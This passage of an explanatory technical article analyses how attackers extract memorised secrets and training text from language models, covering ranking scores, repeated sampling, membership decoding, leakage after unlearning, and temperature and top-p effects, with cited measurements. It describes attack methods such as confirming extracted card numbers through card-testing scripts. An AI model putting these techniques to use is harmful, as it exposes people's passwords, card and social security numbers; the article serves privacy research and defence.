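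In one experiment, researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages and had it write 20 continuations of each. They then ranked the continuations by each of eleven scores and checked whether the top one matched the real next 50 tokens exactly. Most of the scores come from research on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest is the probability the model gives to the continuation. Others use only the least probable tokens, or compare the probability with how well the text compresses, since a repetitive text can be probable without being memorised.

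The simple score ranked the right continuation first for 50.8 percent of the passages, and the best of the other scores did so for 51.0 percent. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0 and 49.2 percent. The size of the model mattered much more than the choice of score. With the simple score, success rose from 19.8 percent for a model with 125 million weights to 70.6 percent for one with 6 billion. *AttenMIA* (2026) instead ranks continuations using signals from inside the network, which only an attacker with the weights can read.

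The sophisticated scores probably add so little because no ranking can help when the right continuation is not among the candidates. Generating more continuations makes the right one likelier to appear, but Al Sahili and colleagues found that the gains diminished after about 20.

About half of the top-ranked continuations were wrong, so the attacker also needs to know which ones to trust. To test this, the researchers took the top continuation of each passage and measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50 percent. The scoring methods differed more here than in the first test. Scoring by the continuation's probability gave 82.6 percent, and comparing that probability with and without the preceding text gave 87.9 percent. This makes sense, because a memorised passage should become much more predictable after the words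 that came before it in training.

Both scores do well on average, but neither lets the attacker confirm most secrets with confidence. If the attacker sets the threshold so that only 5 percent of wrong answers pass, the simple score accepts 37.2 percent of the right ones and the better score accepts 40.9 percent. The benchmark's creators also chose passages that are fairly easy to extract, so an attacker might do worse on other text.

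### Checking outside the model

An attacker can confirm some secrets, such as door codes and passwords, by trying them. Criminals already do this with stolen card numbers. *Protect yourself from card testing*, by the payments company Stripe, describes how they run scripts that save the cards to an online account or make tiny payments, which cardholders are less likely to notice. The same scripts would work on card numbers from a language model.

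*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) reports a test of this kind on tools that suggest code to programmers. Programs sometimes contain passwords or access keys for online services, and the tools can repeat them. The researchers discarded suggestions that did not have the format of a real key, then tried some of the rest that were safe to test on the matching services and found that two worked.

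An attacker who can check guesses elsewhere can also recover a secret that the model has only partly memorised. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of Enron employees who had sent social security or credit card numbers. Within a few hours, their search extracted two card numbers and one social security number out of the ten numbers they tested. One of the social security numbers it missed had an estimated exposure of 22. If the estimate is right, the model rated about 240 of the billion possible numbers at least as probable as the true one, so an attacker who could check all of those would have found it.

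Operators of the outside system can limit how many guesses an attacker checks. Stripe advises merchants to cap attempts from each IP address and to add tests that distinguish people from scripts. A door that locks after five wrong codes protects a code ranked 240th among the attacker's guesses, but not one ranked first.

Outside checks are also limited. They show whether a secret works now, which is usually what a thief wants to know, but not whether it came from the training data. A memorised password will fail if someone has changed it since the model learned it.

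### How this differs from encrypt-and-compare

Both attacks run guesses through a fixed calculation, and neither requires access to where the secret is stored. But a match between ciphertexts is conclusive, because no two messages share a ciphertext, while a high probability from a language model is only evidence. The model may assign 123456789 a high probability because people often write it, even if it was nobody's secret. Canaries avoid this problem because they are random, but an attacker looking for real secrets has to account for it, for example by scoring the same guesses with a model that never saw the data.

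The other difference helps an attacker who targets a language model. A wrong guess about an encrypted message reveals almost nothing except that it is wrong. In the toy version of RSA, the message 7 becomes 13, while 6 becomes 51 and 8 becomes 17, so the ciphertexts don't show that 6 and 8 were close to 7. An attacker on encryption therefore has to supply every guess in full, which makes a random 128-bit string infeasible to find.

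With a language model, the attacker gets feedback after every token. A guess with the first three digits right usually scores better than one with the first three wrong, and the model's probabilities show which digit to try next. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a model trained on 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text, with a canary of eight words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 267,735. There are about 10^43 such sequences (144 bits), more than there are 128-bit strings, so nobody could guess the canary blindly. Yet after training with the canary inserted five times, the version of the model that best predicted new text had memorised it well enough for extraction.

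A secret's length therefore protects it much less in a language model than under deterministic encryption. Length still helps a little, because a longer secret gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and a model can't reveal a string it hasn't memorised.

Sampling does not protect against an attacker who can read the probabilities, because the model computes them before the random draw. In the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, the random number is part of the calculation that produces the ciphertext, so the attacker never sees the result without it. An attacker who sees only sampled text has to do more work, such as asking the same question many times. Commercial services often withhold the probabilities, which is partly why Marek and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini out of their benchmark.

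## Does sampling hide a secret from someone who can ask many times?

An attacker who sees only sampled text can usually ask the same question again. The model trained on the door code outputs it in about one answer in sixteen, so a few dozen answers will probably include it. How well sampling hides a secret therefore depends on the extraction probability and the query budget, which is the number of answers the attacker can obtain.

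### How many answers it takes

Let p be the extraction probability. One answer misses the secret with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is the secret is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker who wants this chance to be at least c needs n to be at least log(1 − c) / log(1 − p). A few values give a feel for the formula:

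| Extraction probability | Answers for a 50% chance | Answers for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 11 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The top row shows the door code, which has a 95 percent chance of appearing in at least one of 47 answers. The bottom row shows the same code for the model that never saw it, where the attacker needs about 30,000 answers for the same chance. Guessing without a model would take fewer tries, because 10,000 guesses made in order cover every code, while samples repeat. When p is small, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p answers.

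The formula assumes that the service draws a fresh answer each time. If it reused the same seed, or stored its first answer and returned it to everyone, asking again would not help the attacker. Even with fresh draws, the attacker has to recognise the right answer in a list, for example by trying each code on the door.

Repetition also helps an attacker against encryption, and at a similar rate, since the chance of at least one success in n samples is at most n times p, the chance of success in a single sample. But an advantage of 2^-100 is still negligible after a million messages, while a chance of 0.0625 becomes a near certainty within a hundred answers. Cryptographers can make the starting probability as small as they like by choosing a longer key, whereas a model's extraction probabilities depend on how the training went and can fall anywhere from zero to one.

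### When the right token comes second

In the original door-code example, greedy decoding outputs the code on the first request, so sampling slows the attacker down. A small change to the probabilities reverses this. Suppose that at the third position the model gives the wrong digit 4 a probability of 0.45 and the right digit 9 a probability of 0.40, and that the other eight digits share the remaining 0.15. The other three positions are unchanged.

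Greedy decoding now outputs 7341 however many times the attacker asks. Sampling outputs the correct code, 7391, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.05, so an attacker who asks 59 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Fresh randomness protects an encrypted message by stopping an attacker from checking guesses at it. In the language model, random sampling can instead reveal the secret, because it sometimes picks the second-ranked 9 over the top choice, and some of the resulting answers are the secret in plain text.

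Such cases occur in real models. The passage on which greedy decoding went wrong after 36 tokens comes from Hayes and colleagues' test of the 12-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of open models. Given the correct preceding text, every token after the missed one was the model's first choice. When they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at T = 1, the model had a 0.162 probability of outputting all 50 tokens correctly, so an attacker would need about six tries on average, or 17 for a 95 percent chance of success. The true passage was more probable as a whole than the greedy output, because the model was less certain of its choices after the wrong token.

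### Measurements on training data

Hayes and colleagues turned this calculation into a measure called (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A training passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if a model prompted with the text before it has a probability of at least p of reproducing it word for word at least once in n independent samples. Their p is the attacker's desired chance of success, such as the 95 percent in the table above, not the extraction probability.

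Someone with the weights can compute this without sampling, by putting the passage's extraction probability into the formula. To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 answers for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the passages turned up about as often as the formula predicts.

The main test used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. The first 50 tokens of each email served as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. With the 2.8-billion-weight model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of the targets. Sampling from the top 40 tokens could extract at most 9.04 percent, nearly seven times as many. It can't extract the rest, however many times the attacker tries, because each contains at least one token that the model ranks below fortieth.

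The 9.04 percent figure sets no limit on how many samples the attacker can draw, so it overstates what anyone could do. A more realistic figure from the same study is 4.4 percent, for an attacker who draws 500,000 samples and wants a 90 percent chance of extracting each email. That is still more than three times the greedy rate.

The gap between greedy decoding and sampling widens with model size. For the 12-billion-weight version, greedy decoding extracted 3.07 percent of the targets, while sampling could extract at most 16.07 percent. Greedy decoding can also rank two models in the wrong order. It extracts a larger share of these emails from Pythia with 1 billion weights than from GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, but sampling extracts more from GPT-Neo at any number of tries.

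With enough tries, a model might by luck output a text that wasn't in its training data. As a control, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 spam emails that the model wasn't trained on. With 500,000 samples and a 90 percent chance of success, they could extract 0.3 percent of these, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron emails. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the Enron results. The comparison is loose, however, because spam may be easier or harder to predict than office correspondence.

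Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, took similar measurements on OPT and Llama, two families of models from Meta. They counted a passage as leaked after X tries if its extraction probability was above 1/X, which by the formula means it has at least a 63 percent chance of appearing. Across five sets of passages, sampling began to leak more than greedy decoding after between 3 and 81 tries, and took more than about 20 in only one case. The usual measure, which allows one answer per passage, understated the leakage by a factor of up to 2.14 for an attacker with 30 tries.

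Tiwari and Suh also found that an attacker who can ask many times should vary the prompt's length. They prompted the models with the 10 to 50 tokens before a four-token name. More text usually helped, but for 33 to 41 percent of the names, a prompt of intermediate length worked better than the longest one.

### When sampling does hide text

An attacker with only a few tries does worse against sampling than against greedy decoding. In the Enron test on the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, Hayes and colleagues found that an attacker needs more than 17 samples per email to match the greedy rate if they want a 50 percent chance of extracting each email, and more than 169 if they want a 99.9 percent chance. An attacker who wants a high chance but has fewer than ten samples extracts almost nothing, so a service that limits the number of requests can get some protection from sampling.

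The probability of sampling a whole secret is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls as the secret gets longer. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at every position. Greedy decoding outputs the text every time, whatever its length. Sampling gets a four-token secret right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so three tries are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Sampling gets a 50-token passage right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so an attacker needs about 580 tries for the same chance.

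As memorisation weakens, the number of samples needed to extract a text soon becomes impractical. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much of several books the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 has memorised, and how much of that text sampling can extract. To tell memorised prose from prose that is merely easy to predict, they paired each book with another by the same author that came out after the model's training data ended. They slid a window along both books, each time giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage of the older book as memorised if its probability was higher than that of every passage in the newer one.

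The newer books often quote older texts, such as Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* novel. The model may well have memorised these quotations, so the researchers removed the ones they could trace. After that, the highest score in a newer book was between 10^-27 and 10^-21, depending on the pair. A passage can therefore be far more probable than unseen prose and still be extremely unlikely to appear in a sample. At p = 10^-21, a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage at least once requires about 3 × 10^21 samples. At a thousand samples per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

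By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. With a budget of 100,000 samples per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3 percent of the book word for word. So sampling hides memorised text amounting to more than half of the novel from anyone who can only ask for text. This is the best evidence so far that sampling protects memorised text. Attackers who can read the probabilities can still detect the weakly memorised passages, as the researchers did.

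Sampling protects a weakly memorised secret roughly in proportion to how hard the secret was to guess before training, so it protects short secrets much less. A passage of prose can count as memorised at a probability of 10^-15, because unseen prose of the same length is even less probable. A four-digit code can't, because a model that never saw it already gives it a probability of about one in 10,000. If training made the code a hundred times more probable, its extraction probability would be 0.01, and an attacker would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of producing it. A random sixteen-digit card number starts from about 10^-16, so even if training made it a million times more probable, the attacker would need 30 billion samples for the same chance.

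### Almost the right text

The sampling figures above require an exact match, but an attacker may not need one. We can extend the formula by letting p be the total probability of all acceptable answers. How much this raises p depends on the kind of text.

Accepting a wrong token adds little for four-token names when sampling is limited to the five most probable tokens. Tiwari and Suh compared the probability of the exact name with the total probability of all versions with one wrong token. Only 5 to 7 percent of names were easier to get with one error than with none. With two errors allowed, the figure was 12 to 15 percent. After a wrong token, the model usually fails to continue correctly. Most of the exceptions had the error at the end, where nothing follows it. For example, one model gave "Gimpo International" a probability of 0.92 and the actual continuation, "Gimpo Airport", only 0.032.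 Sampling from the whole vocabulary produces a much wider range of errors, and at least 36 to 52 percent of names were then easier to get with one token wrong.

Long prose differs because an attacker may accept a near match. Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as a near match if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. Llama 1 13B outputs one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 0.143, but its probability of producing a near match is at least 0.716. An attacker who would accept a near match can therefore expect one from most answers, while an exact copy takes about seven tries on average.

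The effect was larger for Llama 2 70B. In the same novel, Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages with an exact extraction probability below 0.001 but a near-match probability above it. For 1,289 of these, the exact probability was zero because at least one token of the original was not among the 40 most probable. The average near-match probability of the 1,606 was 0.086, and at that probability an attacker would get a near match about once in a dozen tries. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and the model can continue the passage as before after such a change.

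These results don't contradict those of Tiwari and Suh, who studied texts so short that one token is a quarter of the whole. How much an error in a secret matters depends on whether it changes the content or only the formatting. For example, a phone number with spaces in place of hyphens is as useful to a thief as the original.

Estimating the risk of near matches also takes many samples. If the probability of a near match is 0.01, an auditor needs about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If it is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples per passage. An auditor who draws a few dozen answers and sees no leak has therefore learned little about rare leaks.

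### Correcting the one wrong token

When the model ranks the correct next token of a secret second, sampling can still pick it by chance. An attacker who can see token probabilities can instead try to detect where greedy decoding picks the wrong token and correct it. Chen and Shokri call their version of this method "membership decoding" in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*.

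They first measured how common such cases are. They gave the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model passages from seven kinds of training text, including Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. For each of the last ten tokens in a passage, they supplied the correct text up to that point and checked whether the right token was the model's first choice. It was the first choice at all ten positions in 10.5 percent of passages, at nine in 8.2 percent and at eight in 10.6 percent. So greedy decoding misses more passages by one or two tokens (18.8 percent) than it gets right.

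Their method compares the target model with a much smaller one from the same family, which has memorised less. For each of the 20 most probable next tokens, it computes a score. With P for the token's probability under the target model and R for its probability under the small one, the score works out to

P / (0.75 R + 0.25)

The attacker takes the token with the highest score and moves on to the next position. In the altered door code, the target model gives 4 a probability of 0.45 and the right digit, 9, a probability of 0.40. Suppose the small model gives 4 a probability of 0.30 and 9 only 0.10. Then 4 scores 0.95 and 9 scores 1.23, so the attacker picks the right digit. If the small model gave both digits 0.10, 4 would score 1.38 and the attacker would pick the wrong one. The method corrects a mistake only when the wrong token is likely in general, not when it is likely only under the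 target model.

This helps to explain why, across five sizes of Pythia, membership decoding recovered only 4.9 to 9.1 percent of the passages with one misranked token, and less than 1 percent of those with two. Greedy decoding recovers none of either. Membership decoding also failed on about 13 to 16 percent of the passages that greedy decoding gets right, so an attacker would want to run both. Chen and Shokri also drew ten samples for each passage and kept the most probable one, which did not do markedly better. But the Enron results suggest that sampling needs more than ten samples to show its advantage.

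Chen and Shokri's counts probably overstate memorisation, because ten tokens is short enough to guess and the counts include no unseen text for comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 on passages from Wikipedia. Greedy decoding produced the exact next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of passages in the training data and 1.84 percent of passages from articles written after the training data ended, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

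### Models trained to forget

People sometimes want information removed from a trained model. Retraining a large model from scratch without it costs too much, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust the trained weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. They have mostly tested these methods with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If unlearning only moves the right token from first place to second, the model will pass a greedy test, but sampling will still sometimes produce the answer.

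In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the removal had worked. Scholten and colleagues then sampled many answers to each question, counted how many contained the right keyword and computed an upper bound on the chance that the next answer would contain it. This bound was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

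The true leak rates may be lower than their upper bounds, but the bounds become tight with enough samples. If 1,024 samples contained no leak, the upper bound at 99 percent confidence would be about 0.4 percent.

The same researchers also used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the answers and then try to make it forget some of them. For two simple unlearning methods, average leakage over many samples was about the same as under greedy decoding. But the samples varied a lot, and an attacker who can ask many times needs only the one that leaks the most.

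Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this worst case. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. On TOFU, they used a score of 1 if the answer implies the true one and 0 otherwise, with a second model as the judge. For such a score, the measure is simply 1 − (1 − p)^k averaged over the questions, where p is the chance that one answer leaks. They applied it to a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, sampling from the whole vocabulary at T = 1:

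| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| After unlearning with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| After unlearning with RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Never trained on the forgotten answers | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |

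NPO is a widely used unlearning method, BLUR-NPO is a refinement of it, and RULE is the researchers' own method. With 128 answers, the model trained to forget with NPO revealed about three quarters of the information it was supposed to have forgotten.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that never saw the answers (bottom row) also reaches 0.622 after 128 tries by guessing. The questions are about things like an author's field, and 128 different guesses will often include the right one. NPO still exceeds this baseline, by 0.037 after one answer and 0.123 after 128. BLUR-NPO never exceeds it, so its results on this test are not evidence of leftover memory.

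A question from a second benchmark, which uses BBC news articles, shows how hard it is to tell recall from guessing. The question is what new number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. Under greedy decoding, one unlearned model printed a disclaimer about external websites and another began a prayer. When each was sampled 64 times, both gave the right answer, 669, at least once. But the model trained without the article also produced 669 within 64 samples, and a new number close to the old one is a reasonable guess.

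Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that real leakage starts from a single early token. In one case they show, greedy decoding never picks the first token of the sensitive answer, but once sampling happens to pick it, the model gives much higher probability to the tokens that follow. The same happened in the 50-token passage from Pythia after its missed token.

Scholten and colleagues reduced leakage in their tests by making the model's answers nearly fixed, whereas a cryptographer would fix a leaky scheme by adding randomness. They added a penalty during unlearning for spreading probability over many tokens in answers to the forgotten questions, and they set the temperature to zero when the model was very confident. The penalty did not help when Reisizadeh and colleagues tried it with NPO on TOFU. Leakage after 128 answers was 0.764, slightly worse than the 0.745 for NPO alone.

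RULE keeps the randomness and uses it to find leaks. In each round of training, the researchers sample many answers to the forgotten questions, pick out those that reveal the information and also train the model against them. On TOFU, the trained model scores far below the model that never saw the answers, which suggests that it has learned to avoid the right answers. RULE was less successful on the news articles, where the score measures word overlap with the true answer. A single answer scored only 0.15, but the best of 128 still scored 0.68.

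## How much do temperature, top-k and top-p change what comes out?

Most of the extraction figures so far come from sampling at T = 1, often from the 40 most probable tokens. An operator could try to hide more by raising the temperature or sampling from more tokens, and an attacker who controls the settings could do the opposite. Recent measurements suggest that neither change makes much difference within the usual range of settings.

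Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, gave the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model the start of each training document, drew up to 32 continuations and measured how much of the real continuation appeared in them. Maricato then subtracted the same figure for documents outside the training data. The difference stayed between 0.122 and 0.135 for temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 and top-p values from 0.9 to 1. Almost all of it came from computer code, so the result is weak evidence about prose. The measure also takes the best of many continuations, which could hide a drop in the chance that any single one succeeds.

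Newer models show a similar pattern when they recall facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests four open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on 1,094 questions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of complete answers by less than half a percentage point for every model. This is weaker evidence about secrets, because a model can state a fact in many ways but a phone number in only a few.

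### Temperature and the door code

Because probabilities depend on the exponentials of the logits, dividing every logit by T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T:

ratio at temperature T = (ratio at T = 1)^(1/T)

In the original door-code example, the right digit has probability 0.5 and each of the nine wrong digits about 0.056, a ratio of 9. At T = 2 the ratio falls to √9 = 3, so the right digit has probability 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25, and the whole code appears on average once in 256 samples (0.25⁴). At T = 0.5 the ratio rises to 9² = 81, so the right digit has probability 0.9, and the code appears about two times in three.

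Now suppose the model has memorised the code much more strongly and gives each right digit a probability of 0.99. The ratio at T = 1 is then 891. The table gives the chance that one sample contains the whole code:

| Temperature | Right digit at 0.5 when T = 1 | Right digit at 0.99 when T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.656 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.268 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.961 |
| 1.3 | 0.020 | 0.828 |
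| 2 | 0.004 | 0.349 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 makes the weakly memorised code thirteen times rarer. The strongly memorised code still appears in most answers, because its ratio of 891 remains large even after the exponent reduces it.

### What it would take to hide a strongly memorised code

To make the strongly memorised code appear in only one answer in 256, the operator would have to lower the ratio from 891 to 3, which takes a temperature of about 6.2. But temperature acts on every token, whatever the reason for its probability. A model may be just as sure of the second half of a long word, or of the bracket that closes a line of code. If the alternatives to those tokens are as improbable as the wrong digits, the model will get each of them right only a quarter of the time. At that temperature, the toy customer-support assistant would choose deny_request, its lowest-ranked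 option, 18 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

The large vocabularies of real models make high temperatures less practical for the operator. Suppose a token has probability 0.99 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally. At T = 2, each of the others is still very improbable, but together they have 96 percent of the probability. Sampling at this temperature would hide a secret, but it would also turn most of an ordinary answer into gibberish. The equal split is an extreme assumption, since a real model concentrates the remainder on a few plausible alternatives. Still, the long tail of unlikely tokens is one reason to combine temperature with top-k or top-p.

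Temperature also has only a weak effect on extraction from diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers extracted slightly fewer Enron email addresses from one such model when they raised the temperature.

### Tokens with probability zero

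Top-k and top-p sampling set the probability of every excluded token to exactly zero and rescale the rest. If every token of a secret is kept, the secret becomes more likely or stays equally likely. If even one is excluded, the model can't produce the secret from that prompt, however many times an attacker tries.

The altered door code, where the wrong third digit 4 has probability 0.45 and the right one, 9, has 0.40, shows both effects. At T = 1, the chance of sampling 7391 depends on the cut as follows:

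| Setting | Chance of 7391 in one sample |
|---|---|
| No cut | 0.050 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.147 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.343 |
| Top-k, k = 1 (greedy) | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.102 |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 0 |

The strictest cutoff that still allows the 9 makes the model nearly seven times as likely to output the code as it would be with no cutoff. A cutoff one step stricter excludes the 9, so the model cannot output the code.

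But the zero probability applies only to one prompt and one exact string. Different or longer preceding text may raise the missing token's rank enough for the model to produce the secret. The model may still produce a near copy, as happened with *The Great Gatsby*.

Top-k and top-p sampling at their usual settings exclude a lot of text. In the Enron test by Hayes and colleagues, top-40 sampling made about nine in ten targets impossible to generate, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excluded slightly fewer. This gives less protection than it seems to, because most of the excluded text was already hard to extract. A token ranked below fortieth has a probability of at most 1/41, and usually far less, so a target containing several such tokens was very unlikely to be generated even without the cut. The cut also makes the remaining targets easier to extract.

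### An experiment with known numbers of copies

Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, expected top-p sampling to reduce memorised output, because it sometimes picks a token outside the memorised sequence. To test this, they needed to know how often each text appeared in the training data, which is hard to establish for a large web collection. They therefore took about 500,000 web texts from a collection without duplicates and copied some of them, so that 280 texts appeared exactly twice, 280 exactly three times, and so on up to 30 times.

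They fine-tuned two small GPT-Neo models on this data, going through it once. They then prompted each model with the opening of each copied text, and counted the text as memorised only if the model reproduced the rest exactly. These are some of the results:

| Model | Copies | Memorised at top-p 0.2 | Memorised at top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 15 | 10% | 4% |
| 125 million weights | 20 | 69% | 37% |
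| 125 million weights | 25 | 97% | 78% |
| 350 million weights | 25 | 93% | 84% |

At 20 copies, the larger top-p value removes almost half of the exact reproductions, so "ineffectiveness" seems too strong there. At 25 copies, it removes only about a fifth for the smaller model and a tenth for the larger one. The number of copies matters much more than the setting. At a top-p of 0.8, going from 15 copies to 25 raises the smaller model's rate of exact reproduction from 4 to 78 percent.

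Borec and colleagues traced this to the probability the model gives to single tokens. The more often a text appears in the training data, the higher the probability the model gives to its next token. Once that probability passes the top-p threshold, no other token is allowed, so the model always picks that one. In the door-code example, if each right digit had probability 0.9, a top-p of 0.8 would make the code appear every time. Sampling without a cut would produce it about two times in three.

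Even the outputs that didn't match exactly were often close. BLEU-4 measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. For texts with 30 copies, the smaller model's inexact outputs scored 0.84 at top-p 0.2 and 0.71 at top-p 0.8. For texts that appeared once, the score was 0.02 or less.

The experiment tested top-p values only up to 0.8, and the researchers suggest trying 0.9 and 0.95. Both models are also tiny by current standards, and the researchers updated only the parts of the network that earlier work had found most prone to memorisation. The percentages may therefore not carry over to large models, although the explanation about confident tokens doesn't depend on model size.

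Training can also keep a model from memorising repeated text. Apertus, a family of open models, was trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training loss so that the model never learns an unbroken passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports that overlap with training text stayed at its baseline level for passages the models had seen up to 128 times, under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling with p = 0.9. This suggests that the training prevented the memorisation and that the decoding rule had little to do with it.

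### Does randomness work against extraction?

In their 2022 study of memorisation across models, Carlini and colleagues left out random sampling because they wanted to find as much memorised text as possible. Earlier work had shown that sampling produces more new word sequences, and they called the two goals "antithetical". They compared greedy decoding with beam search instead. Beam search with 100 partial answers extracted just under 2 percentage points more on average and at most 5.6 points more, and the two methods gave the same output 45 percent of the time. Judging by these results, the decoding rule has little effect on how much memorised text is extracted.

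A year later, *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found much larger differences. It used the usual test, which gives the model 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. With greedy decoding, the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo reproduced 37.0 percent of the test passages. Beam search with two partial answers raised this to 50.6 percent, and keeping more than two added almost nothing.

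The most likely explanation for the disagreement is the choice of passages. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included texts that occurred hundreds of times, which greedy decoding can often extract. Yu and colleagues used a benchmark of passages that are fairly easy to extract but appear only once, so greedy decoding probably misses many of them by a single token. Keeping a second partial answer is often enough to recover such passages.

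Yu and colleagues also tried sampling several candidates and keeping the most probable one. A top-p of about 0.6 worked best, improving on their baseline by 31 percent, and both smaller and larger values did worse. Raising k in top-k sampling reduced the share of exact matches. At higher temperatures, the attacker needed more candidates to get the right one. Penalising repeated words, a common way to make text less monotonous, mostly hurt extraction.

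The altered door code shows why a middle temperature can be best for an attacker. Greedy decoding never produces the code, and sampling at T = 1 produces it only 5 percent of the time, because the model also makes mistakes at the other positions. At about T = 0.3, the other digits are nearly certain and the 9 still has a 40 percent chance, so the whole code appears in about 40 percent of answers.

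The best setting for an attacker also depends on the number of tries. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, an attacker who got one answer per email and wanted at least a 10 percent chance of extracting each one did best by sampling from very few tokens. Sampling from the top two extracted about 1.5 percent of the emails, compared with 1.3 percent for greedy decoding and less than either for the top 40 or 80. With more answers per email, the wider settings extracted more than the narrow ones. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, overstates the case in describing random methods as consistently better than greedy decoding at revealing training data. That is true for an attacker with enough tries, but when Borec and colleagues allowed one try per text, greedy decoding did better.

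*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that running a passage through the model once is enough to compute its extraction probability for every top-k setting, so an auditor doesn't have to pick one.

### Greedy and sampled conversations

Conversations add another complication, because each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, ran 200 ten-turn conversations with each of three open models trained on the Enron emails. The first turn was the opening of a real email, and the later turns were fixed requests for contact details. They counted the real addresses and phone numbers that a model produced without having them in its input. When the model could see the whole conversation, it disclosed this many per conversation on average:

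| Model | Greedy | Sampling (T = 0.7, top-p 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.28 | 1.57 |

Every model disclosed more items with sampling. Some of these may be good guesses, since many Enron addresses follow a pattern, but guessing from names alone would have succeeded much less often.

The result changed when the researchers cleared the history, so that the model received only the latest request. Pythia 12B then disclosed 3.40 items per conversation under greedy decoding and, judging by the paper's other figures, fewer than two under sampling. But most of the greedy total was the same three contact details. Every conversation used identical prompts from the second turn on, so greedy decoding gave identical replies to them in all 200. Those prompts would have given an attacker nothing new after the first conversation.

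### When temperature does mislead an attacker

Changing the temperature is more useful against an attacker who wants a statistic about the training data. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes an attack that estimates the share of women in a dataset by generating many texts from a model fine-tuned on it. When the true share was 30 percent, the attack estimated 20.0 percent at T = 0.5, 35.5 percent at T = 1 and 45.9 percent at T = 3.5.

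These shifts are close to what the ratio rule predicts. If we treat the estimate at T = 1 as the probability of a single token, the rule gives 23 percent at T = 0.5 and 46 percent at T = 3.5. The rule fits less well for a dataset that was half female, where it predicts almost no change but the estimates ranged from 44.7 to 56.6 percent. A text reveals its subject's sex through many words, so a calculation for one token can't account for all of the change.

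The researchers warn that the defence may fail against an attacker who knows the default temperature. In the 30 percent case, the attack estimated 41.5 percent at T = 1.5. Such an attacker could apply the rule in reverse to get 37 percent, close to the 35.5 percent the attack estimated with no defence.

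## Can a guess be confirmed from sampled text alone?

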